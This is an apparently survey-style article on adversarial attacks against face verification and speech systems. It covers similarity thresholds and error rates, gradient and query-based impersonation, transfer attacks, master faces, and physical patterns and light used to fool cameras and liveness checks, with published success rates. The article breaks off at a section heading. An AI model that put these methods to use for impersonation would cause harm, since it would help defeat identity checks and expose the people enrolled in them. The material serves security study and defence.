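# Face verification and speech recognition under targeted manipulation

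## How face and speech systems decide, and where they can be manipulated

Face verification automatically compares two face images to decide whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, open bank accounts with a selfie and pass through automated border gates. Speech recognition automatically converts spoken words into text, and is used in dictation software, captions, telephone menus and voice assistants. Speaker verification also processes speech, but it checks identity, as face verification does. It decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be, regardless of what they say.

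All three now run on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that developers tune on large collections of examples. They make few mistakes on ordinary input, but an attacker can often construct an input that produces a particular wrong answer. Such inputs rarely occur by accident. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an input altered by optimisation (many small adjustments towards a goal) so that a model gives a wrong answer. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes alterations to face photographs that people cannot see but that change the system's decision. Following a face, and then a sentence, through the processing helps explain how this can happen in systems with error rates well below one per cent.

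### From a photograph to a match

Face verification checks a person's claimed identity by comparing a new image of their face with a reference, which is a stored image or data computed from it. A phone keeps the reference on the device. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies login and identity products, describes remote identity checks in which the reference is the portrait in an identity document, read from a photograph of the document or from its chip. The system compares this portrait with a selfie. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, unlike identification, where software searches for a face among many stored ones.

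A detector first finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotating and scaling the image until they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of its errors. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting, for instance by generating a frontal view of a turned head.

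A neural network then converts the prepared picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 is a common length) that represents the face. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting its settings so that embeddings of the same person end up close together and embeddings of different people end up far apart. Nobody assigns the individual numbers a meaning such as "width of nose".

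To compare two embeddings a and b, most systems use cosine similarity, which measures whether the two lists point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths as vectors. For two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, a near match, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a fixed threshold. Because this step compares only the lists, any input that produces a similar enough list will pass, whether or not a person would see a resemblance.

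### From sound to text, and from sound to a speaker

Speech recognition starts with a waveform. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage, typically 16,000 times a second. Software cuts these measurements into overlapping slices about 25 milliseconds long, starting a new slice about every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it computes the energy in several dozen frequency bands. These energies are the acoustic features, and together they form an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

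A network called the encoder turns the features into a sequence of vectors, each of which carries information about its own moment and about the speech around it. The decoder then writes the text piece by piece, where a piece is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, given the sound and the text so far, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

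P(text | sound) = P(piece 1 | sound) × P(piece 2 | piece 1, sound) × …

The software looks for a text with a high total score. Some recognisers have no step-by-step decoder and instead label each slice of audio with a letter or a blank, then merge the repeats. A word half drowned out by a passing lorry can still be recognised correctly because the words around it make it likely.

Speech recognition accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Recognisers normally have no threshold for accepting or rejecting a speaker. Most return their most probable text for any sound they receive, so an attacker has to make the target sentence more probable than any other.

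Speaker verification starts with the same stages as speech recognition and then works like face verification. Its network condenses the whole recording into a single voice embedding. The system compares this with an embedding from an earlier recording of the claimed person and applies a threshold to the similarity score. Developers train a speech recogniser to give the same text whoever is speaking, and a speaker verifier to give nearly the same embedding whatever a person says. A bank's telephone line may run both on one call, and an attack that changes the output of one need not change the output of the other.

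The international vocabulary that the FIDO Alliance reproduces defines a biometric claim as a claim that a person is, or is not, the bodily source of a stored reference. Face verification and speaker verification test such claims. Speech recognition does not, so it is not strictly a biometric technology, although product descriptions often group all "voice" functions together.

### One threshold, two error rates

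A system with a threshold can make two kinds of error. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a rate for each. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of photo pairs showing the same person whose similarity scores fall below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs showing different people whose scores are at or above it. The two people in each of these pairs should be alike in sex, age and ethnicity, because people who differ widely in these respects are too easy to tell apart for the comparison to be informative.

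Suppose that ten same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.73, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41, and ten pairs of different people score 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.11, 0.05 and −0.03. (The numbers are invented, and real tests use millions of pairs.) Moving the threshold then has this effect:

| Threshold | Same-person scores below it | FNMR | Different-person scores at or above it | FMR |
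|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0% | 0.58, 0.47 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 10% | 0.58 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.55, 0.41 | 20% | none | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 | 40% | none | 0% |

No setting gets rid of both errors, because the two groups of scores overlap. The operator has to choose, and a border agency will choose differently from a photo album. The score itself is no guide to how sure one should be: NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, and that developers use scales as different as 0 to 1 and 300 to 10,000. An FNMR therefore means little unless the FMR at the same threshold stands next to it. (The related terms false accept rate and false reject rate apply to whole transactions, in which a person may get several tries.)

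NIST runs an ongoing public test of this kind, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), as revised in 2025, allows a developer to submit a new algorithm every four months. The most used figure is the FNMR at an FMR of one in a million on "visa-border" pairs, which match a good visa photograph against a webcam picture from a border crossing. *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that two developers shared the best value, 0.14%, in NIST's update of 6 November 2026. At that rate, the system wrongly rejects about one in 700 genuine comparisons, at a setting where it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million.

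Most developers are some way behind the leader. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor page based on NIST's table as of 19 October 2026, gives the same best value and a median across developers of 0.78%. It also lists the March 2023 results, when the best value was 0.16%, so the top result has barely changed in three and a half years. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* calculates from the published results that roughly three in ten algorithms have an FNMR above 2.5% on the same test, the limit NIST set for new entrants to its one-to-many evaluation from 30 November 2026.

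Among the leading algorithms, poor photographs raise the error rate far more than a weaker algorithm does. Biometric Update reports a best FNMR of 0.28% when both images come from border crossings, and 3.72% for pictures from self-service kiosks, where travellers often look down or stand half out of the frame. These two figures are less certain than the visa-border one, because an earlier article on the September release, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), listed single developers at 0.16% and 0.53% on those tests, and neither result appears in the November ranking. Neurotechnology reports a best kiosk result of 3.34%, but at the more lenient FMR of one in 100,000.

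### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere with the processing chain at four points. The first is the scene in front of the sensor, where the attacker can present a false face or voice to a genuine camera or microphone (a presentation attack), wear something that changes how the network encodes a real face, or play a manipulated sound into a room. The manipulation must still work despite distance, lighting, echo and sensor noise.

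Attackers can also manipulate the path from sensor to model. In an injection attack, an attacker who controls the phone or computer used for capture feeds in data that no camera or microphone recorded. This gives the attacker control over every pixel and sound sample. Laboratory experiments that alter an image file and pass it straight to a network implicitly assume the same control. That control is hard to get at a border gate with a sealed camera, but a transcription service that accepts audio files from anyone gives it to every user.

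Attackers can also target the model itself. Someone who can slip examples into the training data or alter the finished network can plant an error that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal. Kilany and Mahfouz call tampering with the training data "poisoning" and contrast it with "evasion", in which the attacker changes only the input.

Lastly, an attacker can manipulate the stored reference. If the image in the passport or the voice recording in the bank's files is wrong, every later comparison can work correctly and still admit the wrong person. Speech recognition has no such reference, so this manipulation is possible only in the two biometric systems.

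### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, such as a given identity or sentence, while an untargeted attack accepts any error. For example, an untargeted attack on a speech recogniser might make it garble a sentence, while a targeted one might make it write "open the front door" when somebody has said something else. These terms don't fit face verification perfectly because its only outputs are "match" and "no match", so the distinction depends on whose reference the face is compared with. Kilany and Mahfouz call it impersonation when the attacker wants to match a different, legitimate user, and obfuscation when the attacker wants to avoid matching his or her own stored image. Impersonating a chosen person is the targeted case.

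Impersonating someone is generally harder than evading a match. An altered face can evade a match by moving away from its own reference embedding in nearly any direction, but to impersonate someone it has to land in one small neighbourhood of an enormous space. A bank can therefore learn rather little about impersonation from a high success rate for untargeted attacks. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse when an abstract mentions only that an attack "succeeded".

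The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure, parameters and any defences. They can therefore compute the gradient, which shows whether to slightly raise or lower the value of each pixel or sound sample to increase the score of the wanted answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, and what they can learn by querying the system varies. Some services return a score for each query, others return only a yes or no, and sometimes the attacker cannot query the system at all before the real attempt.

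An attacker in that last situation depends on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also works against another. The attacker can create the example on a substitute network, with full knowledge of that network, and hope that it also works on the target. It sometimes does, presumably because networks trained for the same task on similar data come to rely on similar features. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate "semi-white-box" case, in which the attacker needs the target model while training a generator of adversarial images, but not afterwards.

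According to the same survey, white-box attacks are unlikely to be available in the real world because developers usually keep their models' settings private. This is often true of commercial face products, but not of products built on open models. OpenAI, for example, published the complete weights of its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. When a product uses an open model like this, attackers have white-box access to that component.

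### Why a low false match rate does not limit a targeted attack

A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million gives the odds of success only for an impostor who presents his own unaltered face and picks a victim at random. Testers call this a zero-effort attempt. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance document records that "zero-effort" replaced the term "active impostor attempt" in April 2017, and the newer term is a fairly exact description of what such a test measures. The same document notes that testers used to call comparisons between different people "impostor trials", and cautions that these trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors".

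Written out, the two quantities are plainly different. With f for the network that turns an image into an embedding, s for the similarity and t for the threshold, the false match rate is a probability over pairs of different people in a test collection:

FMR = P[ s(f(x), f(y)) ≥ t ]

A targeted attack on one stored reference r succeeds if the attacker can find at least one input, among all the inputs x that he is able to produce, for which

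s(f(x), f(r)) ≥ t

The first expression is an average over images that nobody designed to match, while the second is about whether an exception exists and whether someone can find it. The average can be tiny however many exceptions exist, as long as ordinary photographs rarely hit them. In the invented example above, the measured FMR was zero at a threshold of 0.60, but the system would still accept an input that scored 0.61.

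Face verification systems can mistake one person for another without any tampering. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on photographs of twins, most of which came from festivals for twins in the United States. They set each threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 among same-sex strangers in police photographs. At that setting, five of the most accurate algorithms declared a match for 99.5% or 99.6% of comparisons between identical twins, nearly 10,000 times the rate the threshold was set to give, and for 78% to 85% of comparisons between fraternal twins of the same sex. The fraternal figures are based on few people, because about nine tenths of the festival images showed identical twins. Algorithms that did better on the general population did no better on twins, and a threshold high enough to separate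 twins would have rejected too many genuine users to be usable.

An average false match rate (FMR) covers groups with very different rates, and twins are an extreme case. In NIST's one-to-many test, one algorithm produced false alarms about 200 times as often for searches of East Asian women as for searches of European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In one-to-one verification, Biometric Update found the largest disparity among people from West Africa for 97.3% of the algorithms it analysed, and among women for 98.8%. An attacker who knows these patterns can exploit them to get a false match more often than the average FMR suggests.

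An attacker who can choose his victim is also more likely to succeed, because a small chance of matching any one user adds up over many users. Suppose an impostor with an unaltered face targets a system with a million enrolled users and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that he matches at least one user is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. He would have to try accounts to find out which one, and a limit on attempts would slow him down a great deal.

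Optimisation is a much more efficient way to find a match than random guessing. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a threshold of 0.4 is about nine standard deviations away and random guessing would almost never reach it. Real faces are not spread evenly, as twins show, so they match by chance more often than this suggests. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face networks, contains 37,632 numbers. An attacker with the gradient can work out which way to change each one, and these small changes can add up to a large change in the embedding.

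The threshold still matters because it limits casual fraud, and a stricter setting usually forces an attacker to reach a higher score. But we can't tell from the FMR how much harder this makes an attack. That depends on how much the attacker knows about the model and what they can change, which might be every pixel of a file or only a strip of the face in front of a real camera. Measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal under such conditions, requires separate experiments.

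## Altering a digital image so that a face model matches the wrong person

An attacker has the most freedom when he can hand the system a finished image file. Suppose he has a photograph x of himself, a photograph r of the victim, and a copy of the face network f. He looks for a set of changes d, one for each colour value in his photograph, that solves this problem:

maximise s(f(x + d), f(r)), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

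Here s is the cosine similarity, d is the change made to the image, and e is the largest change allowed to any single colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so most people would not notice the difference with e = 4. Any similarity above the system's threshold is a safety margin, which helps if the image also has to work on a different model. Some researchers limit the overall size of d instead of the change to each value, so the limits in different papers are often not comparable.

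### Why many tiny changes add up

The gradient g lists, for each colour value, how fast the similarity rises as that value rises. For small changes, the effects simply add:

s(f(x + d), f(r)) ≈ s(f(x), f(r)) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + …

The attacker makes the sum largest by raising every value with a positive slope by e and lowering every value with a negative slope by e. The gain is then e times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

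Suppose that changing any one of the 37,632 values in a 112 by 112 colour image by one level raises or lowers the similarity by only 0.000003. If every value changes by four levels (e = 4) in the direction that raises the similarity, the total gain is 4 × 37,632 × 0.000003, or about 0.45, which is enough to make most pairs of strangers match. If changes of the same size have random signs, as in ordinary camera noise, they mostly cancel. The total is then typically about 0.002, which barely affects the comparison.

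The formula holds only close to the original photograph, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 still takes the whole step at once. Later methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) compared several such methods on pairs made from 10 attackers' photographs and 100 victims' photographs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the one-step method impersonated the victim in 85.4% to 99.8% of pairs, depending on which of three networks was attacked. A multi-step version succeeded in 100% of pairs on all three.

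### How far the embedding has to move

The embedding does not have to move far. In an idealised model, each embedding is a random direction in a space of 512 dimensions. A general result proved in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) implies that the squared cosine between two such directions averages 1/512. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044. For a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the threshold is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, at a cosine near 0.21 or an angle of about 78 degrees.

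In this model, the embeddings of two strangers are typically 90 degrees apart. An attacker has to turn his embedding only about 12 degrees toward the victim's for the system to accept it, which still leaves the two embeddings far apart.

A region containing only a millionth of all directions can be this wide because, in 512 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one. About two thirds lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. A region can therefore be very hard to hit by chance and still have its edge close to every starting point. Tightening the FMR from one in a thousand to one in a million moves that edge by only about four degrees.

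Real embeddings are not spread evenly, and real thresholds are higher. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, give typical thresholds for six face models as distances between embeddings. Converted to cosines, they compare with the idealised model as follows:

| FMR | Threshold for random directions | Angle | Typical threshold in the six models | Angle |
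|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.10 | 84° | 0.22 | 77° |
| One in 1,000 | 0.14 | 82° | 0.30 | 72° |
| One in 10,000 | 0.16 | 81° | 0.37 | 68° |

Random directions would produce roughly these higher thresholds in a space of about 100 dimensions. This fits what Kim and colleagues found when they tried to generate sets of faces whose embeddings were all at right angles to one another. Their procedure could fail to converge for more than 256 faces, and they suspect that faces occupy only part of the space. Strangers' embeddings are thus more alike than random directions are, and developers have to set higher thresholds to tell them apart. The attacker has to move the embedding further than in the idealised case, but the multi-step method's perfect scores show that an attacker with access to the gradient can still do so.

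### Carrying the picture over to another model

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient has to rely on transfer from a substitute model or on queries to the target.

How well a picture transfers depends heavily on how the attacker made it. In Huang et al.'s comparison, the multi-step gradient method reached 80.2% to 97.6% on three models it had never used. A 2017 method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that works, also scored 100% on the known models but only 7.1% to 9.1% on the unknown ones, even after Huang et al. adjusted it to overshoot the threshold by half. Its pictures were far closer to the originals, with an average squared pixel error of 1.4, against 36.3 for the multi-step method. A change that barely works on one network presumably exploits details specific to that network, and other networks have different boundaries.

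Attackers can improve transfer by optimising against several substitute models at once. In one test by Huang et al., images built with a single substitute succeeded against an unseen model 69.5% of the time. Adding three more substitutes, trained with different objectives, raised this to 91.4%, but adding four further networks made almost no difference.

Transfer also depends on whose face is in the picture. Kim and colleagues altered photographs from two collections so that they would no longer match the person shown, which is the easier, untargeted task. On the model used to make the changes, 99.8% of attempts succeeded for both collections. On a different model, the rate was 87.6% for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an old collection of press photographs, and 5.3% for FairFace, which its makers balanced across ethnic groups. More than three quarters of the people in LFW and in a widely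 used training set are white, compared with fewer than a quarter in FairFace. Kim and colleagues conclude that two networks agree less about faces that were rare in training. Most transfer rates in this literature come from LFW, so they may not hold for other populations.

### Searching by queries

An attacker who can send pictures to the target system does not need a substitute model. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to a picture and checking whether each one raises the score. If the system returns only "match" or "no match", a small change nearly always leaves the answer the same, so these trials rarely show which changes help.

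The attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) starts with the victim's photograph, which the system accepts, and changes it step by step towards the attacker's photograph. It keeps a step only if the new picture is closer to the attacker's photograph and the system still matches it to the victim. The final picture looks like the attacker, but the system accepts it as the victim.

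Choosing the steps is difficult because a random step in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction the attacker wants, so it hardly ever brings the picture closer. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of random tries per useful step grows with the square of the number of pixel values. They therefore tilted each step towards the attacker's photograph, searched on a coarse 45 by 45 grid, and favoured directions that had worked before. They also reported a successful attack on a real-world system.

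Even so, the search took many queries, from 1,000 to 100,000 per picture in their comparisons. A limit of a few attempts per account would stop it, but a comparison service that accepts unlimited requests from any customer would not. Operators can also watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures, and researchers have published detectors for this.

### A synthetic face built from a fixed set of scores

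At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues presented a "non-adaptive" attack, in which the attacker chooses all the queries before seeing any answers. The attacker generates a new face that the system accepts as the target, though it is visibly of a different sex or ethnicity, rather than disguising a change to an existing photograph.

The method exploits the tendency of faces that share an attribute, such as being female, to lie in the same region of a face model's embedding space. Kim and colleagues took about 41,000 photographs of women and computed the 100 main directions along which their embeddings vary. They then used an inverse model, a network that generates a face from an embedding, to turn mixtures of these directions into pictures. The resulting faces looked like women. The procedure also worked for men and for several ethnic groups, but less well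 for young children and people wearing hats.

The geometry explains why such a region is useful to an attacker. For a random target in d dimensions, the nearest point in a region spanned by k directions has a typical cosine similarity of

√(k/d) = √(100/512) ≈ 0.44

The open models in these experiments had thresholds between 0.18 and 0.24, so for a typical man, the region of women's faces contains a point well inside the zone that the system would accept as him. Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs at least d × t² directions for a threshold t. This is about 30 directions at a threshold of 0.24 and 60 at 0.34, the strictest setting usual in many systems according to Kim and colleagues.

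The attacker still has to find that point in a model he cannot inspect. He prepares one face for each of the 100 directions and has the system compare each face with the target's photograph. The 100 scores locate the target much as distances to landmarks would. He then combines the same faces in his own open model, in proportions calculated from the scores, and the inverse model turns the result into an image. The method works to the extent that both models arrange the 100 faces similarly. Kim and colleagues tested this on open models and found that it was mostly true.

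Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack uses "a single non-adaptive query consisting of 100 face images", but this omits a preparatory step. Because the landmark faces are not exactly at right angles, the attacker also needs the scores between all pairs of them, up to 10,000 in total. The attacker can collect these scores once and reuse them for every target.

The main test was against CompareFaces, a commercial service from Amazon. An attempt counted as a success only if the service matched the generated face to the target and classified it as the chosen sex, which was always the opposite of the target's.

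| Target photographs | Sex of the generated face | Success at threshold 0.8, no queries | Success at 0.8, with queries | Success at 0.99, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 47.96% | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| LFW | Female | 23.80% | 86.46% | 4.51% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 91.00% | 12.33% |

The value 0.8 is the service's default, and Amazon recommends 0.99 for police work. Transfer alone failed almost completely on FairFace, so the scores account for nearly all of the success there. With a different inverse model, success fell to between 67% and 84% at the default and never exceeded 3.3% at 0.99. On a third collection, of celebrity portraits, success ranged from 92.0% to 99.2% at the default and from 8.6% to 41.0% at 0.99.

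These percentages are hard to relate to the FMRs at which a bank or border agency would operate. Amazon reports confidence on its own scale, and the experiments do not establish which FMR its default threshold corresponds to. For the open models, Kim and colleagues mostly used the thresholds that gave the best overall accuracy. On one collection, that threshold produced an FMR of about 1%, roughly ten thousand times the rate in NIST's visa test.

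Kim and colleagues also say that they registered generated faces as profile pictures on three dating apps, then passed the apps' live verification by showing the camera their own, quite different faces. They do not say how many attempts this took, so their account shows that the attack can work outside the laboratory but not how often it does.

The method depends on the scores, so a service that returned only "match" or "no match" would force the attacker to fall back on transfer or a long search. Kim and colleagues object that European law may oblige operators to explain decisions and that scores are the usual way to do so, but such a duty need not require showing scores to anyone who submits a picture.

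### One picture that matches two people

Huang et al. set a stricter goal: the altered picture must match both the attacker and the victim. They consider an attendance system that lets employees submit their own portraits. A dishonest employee submits an altered photograph of an accomplice, and the software accepts it because it resembles the employee's earlier portraits closely enough. From then on, the accomplice can check in as the employee with his own unaltered face.

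In Huang et al.'s worked example, a service from the Chinese provider Aliyun rated the accomplice's real photograph below 15% similar to the employee's portraits. The altered photograph scored between 69% and 73% against those portraits, which meets the 69% threshold Aliyun recommends for adding a picture to a person's file. It also scored 70% against a new photograph of the accomplice. Huang et al. argue that an administrator would accept the altered photograph because it shows no visible tampering. But it still looks like the accomplice, so an administrator who knows the employee could well notice that it shows someone else.

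AdvFaceGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. One generates a change to the photograph, and the other evaluates whether the result looks real. Several face models also score how closely the result matches the person photographed and the intended false match. Training took more than five days, but the trained network takes a quarter of a second to process a new pair of faces.

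On three open models not used in the training, the pictures matched the victim in 83.5% to 99.2% of attempts and both people in 81.8% to 96.0%. The thresholds for these models were meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%, but Huang et al. measured rates between 0.4% and 1.9% on random pairs, so the models were easier to fool than the intended rate suggests.

The results on commercial comparison services are more informative, because the providers themselves recommend thresholds for stated FMRs:

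| Service | Matches the victim, FMR one in 1,000 | Matches the victim, FMR one in 10,000 | Matches both people, FMR one in 1,000 | Matches both people, FMR one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 93.5% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | 88.2% | 76.5% | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | 95.3% | 89.8% | 84.4% | 68.3% |

Making the false match rate (FMR) ten times stricter lowered the success of plain impersonation by only 6 to 14 percentage points. It had a much larger effect on the crude one-step gradient method, whose success rate on Aliyun fell from 25.2% to 5.0%. These results are consistent with the geometry, since a stricter FMR moves the edge of the accepted region only slightly. All three providers also recommend a threshold for an FMR of one in 100,000, but Huang et al. report no results at that setting.

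An older method, Sibling-Attack (2023), did slightly better than AdvFaceGAN at plain impersonation, with success rates of 82.0% to 92.0% at the stricter thresholds, but it altered the pictures much more visibly and matched both people far less often. Comparisons with the other methods are less reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For example, one lists a 95.6% success rate for the older method AdvFaces, while another lists 89.1% on the same model.

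AdvFaceGAN tended to fail when the two people differed in sex or skin tone. The attack by Kim and colleagues works across these differences, but it creates its image from scratch, whereas AdvFaceGAN has to keep the accomplice's photograph nearly intact. Huang et al. also state that their method works only on digital files. An attacker who has to get past a live camera needs something that still works when filmed, such as specially patterned glasses.

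### Master faces

All the attacks so far aim at one known person and need a photograph of that person. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, claimed that an attacker could do without one. They looked for a "master face", a single picture that matches as many people as possible:

maximise, over pictures x, the number of people i for whom s(f(x), f(rᵢ)) ≥ t

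The number of people a face matches changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. The search instead used an evolutionary method, which generates many synthetic faces, keeps the ones that match the most people, and varies those.

The researchers tested the networks FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. They optimised each master face on 4,038 people from LFW and then tried it on 1,711 others. The best faces matched 16.6% of these people on FaceNet, 17.6% on SphereFace and 21.6% on Dlib. For the first two networks, the threshold gave a false match rate of about one in a thousand, so an ordinary picture would match about two of the 1,711 people, whereas the best master faces matched about 300. Sets of nine master faces matched between 44% and 64% of the whole collection, but in that experiment the faces were optimised and scored on the same people.

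If embeddings were spread perfectly evenly, every picture would match the same share of people, the false match rate (FMR), and no master face could exist. A master face can exist only where a model places many people's embeddings close together, and Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from these dense areas. Many of the master faces that Shmelkin and colleagues found looked elderly. Shmelkin and colleagues point out that the older white men in LFW vary less than the younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

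Even when a model places many faces close together in its embedding space, an attacker needs an image, not just a point near those faces. For Dlib, Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points that together were within matching distance of about 92% of the people. But when they trained a network to generate faces from those points, the software detected a face in only two of the nine images, and the best image matched about 2% of people.

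Terhörst and colleagues replied in 2022 that the danger was much smaller than it looked. They tested both groups' published master faces against six newer models and three larger collections of photographs. At an FMR of one in a thousand, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would. They did no better on LFW, even though both groups had used much of that collection to make them. The master faces had evidently adapted to particular networks and failed because the networks tested were different.

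Terhörst and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that one master face could match only a negligible share of people at the usual 128 or 512 dimensions. Their argument assumes a model that separates all people perfectly, so that no two of them match. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of people who fit into the space grows exponentially, but the number whom one master face can match grows much more slowly. They calculated this only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to higher dimensions, and they recommend using the result only for orders of magnitude. The assumption is also strong, because master faces rely on the model separating some people badly, and the results on twins and demographic groups show that current models still do so.

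The experiment is more convincing than the theory. It shows that old master faces fail on new models, which Shmelkin and colleagues had never denied, but it does not test whether a new search against a new model would succeed, which is the question that matters to an operator. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), an extension of the original work, did run the search on more recent networks and added tests on a more ethnically diverse collection. It reports high impersonation rates for faces that had to pass a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional model at once. An attacker who knows which model a system runs may therefore still find a master face for it, but one who has to guess the model would probably do no better than a stranger trying to pass as the user without a master face.

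## Altering a real face: glasses, patches, make-up and light

In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the camera sees, for instance by wearing a printed pattern or shining light on his face. An attacker at a border gate or an office door has to do this because he cannot submit an image file.

### From the printer to the network

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers published since 2016. It describes two conversions that a physical attack requires and a digital attack avoids. The attacker turns a computed pattern into an object, and the camera turns the object back into pixels. Both conversions lose information. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a sticker bends to follow the curve of a forehead. A turned head foreshortens the pattern, and at a greater distance the pattern covers fewer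 pixels and loses fine detail. The camera also adjusts brightness and colour balance before the face software resamples the picture.

A change of four colour levels out of 255, as in the digital attacks, is easily lost by the time a camera has captured the face. The attacker also can't alter the background or, in practice, his whole face. A pattern that covers a tenth of a 112 by 112 image contains about 3,760 colour values instead of 37,632. By the same rough estimate as before, each value would have to change by 40 levels instead of 4 to raise the similarity by 0.45, which anyone would notice. Researchers therefore usually make a worn pattern look like an ordinary object, such as a pair of garish glasses, rather than try to make it invisible.

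Many of them also add penalties to the calculation. One penalty discourages colours that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. Another, called total variation, discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns look less odd and lose less when the camera blurs them.

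### Averaging over many conditions

The main remedy is to optimise the pattern for many simulated conditions at once. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, and for impersonation it can be written as

maximise over p: E[ s(f(t(x, p)), f(r)) ], with t drawn at random from T

Here p is the pattern, x is the attacker's face and r is the victim's reference. T is a range of conditions, such as angles, distances and kinds of lighting, and t(x, p) is the picture of the attacker wearing the pattern under one of these conditions. E is the average. A computer draws a batch of random conditions, works out which change to the pattern would raise the average similarity, makes that change and repeats with a new batch. An attacker who wants to avoid being matched minimises the similarity to his own reference instead.

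Suppose there are four lighting conditions and a pattern works when it scores above a threshold of 0.30. One pattern scores 0.60 in daylight and 0.10 in the other three conditions, while another scores 0.35 in all four. A search that simulated only daylight would choose the first pattern, which fails in the other three conditions. A search that used the average score would choose the second, which always works, because its average is 0.35 and the first pattern's is 0.225. But a pattern that scored 0.80 in two conditions and zero in the other two would have a higher average, 0.40, and work in only half the conditions.

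In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by maximising the share of simulated conditions in which the attack worked. They were looking for a colour of light that would get a photograph past a liveness check, which is software that tries to tell a living face from a picture or a mask. When the search ignored changing conditions, it needed 76 queries on average, and the colour it found worked in 53% of random conditions. Including changing conditions in the search raised that share to 87% but took 24,315 queries.

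Averaging protects a pattern only against the conditions its maker thought of. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, describes a sticker attack called PadvFace that simulates colour errors, bending stickers and changing light. These additions make the simulation more realistic, but a camera at a real door may still alter the image in ways the simulation leaves out.

### Glasses, hats and forehead patches

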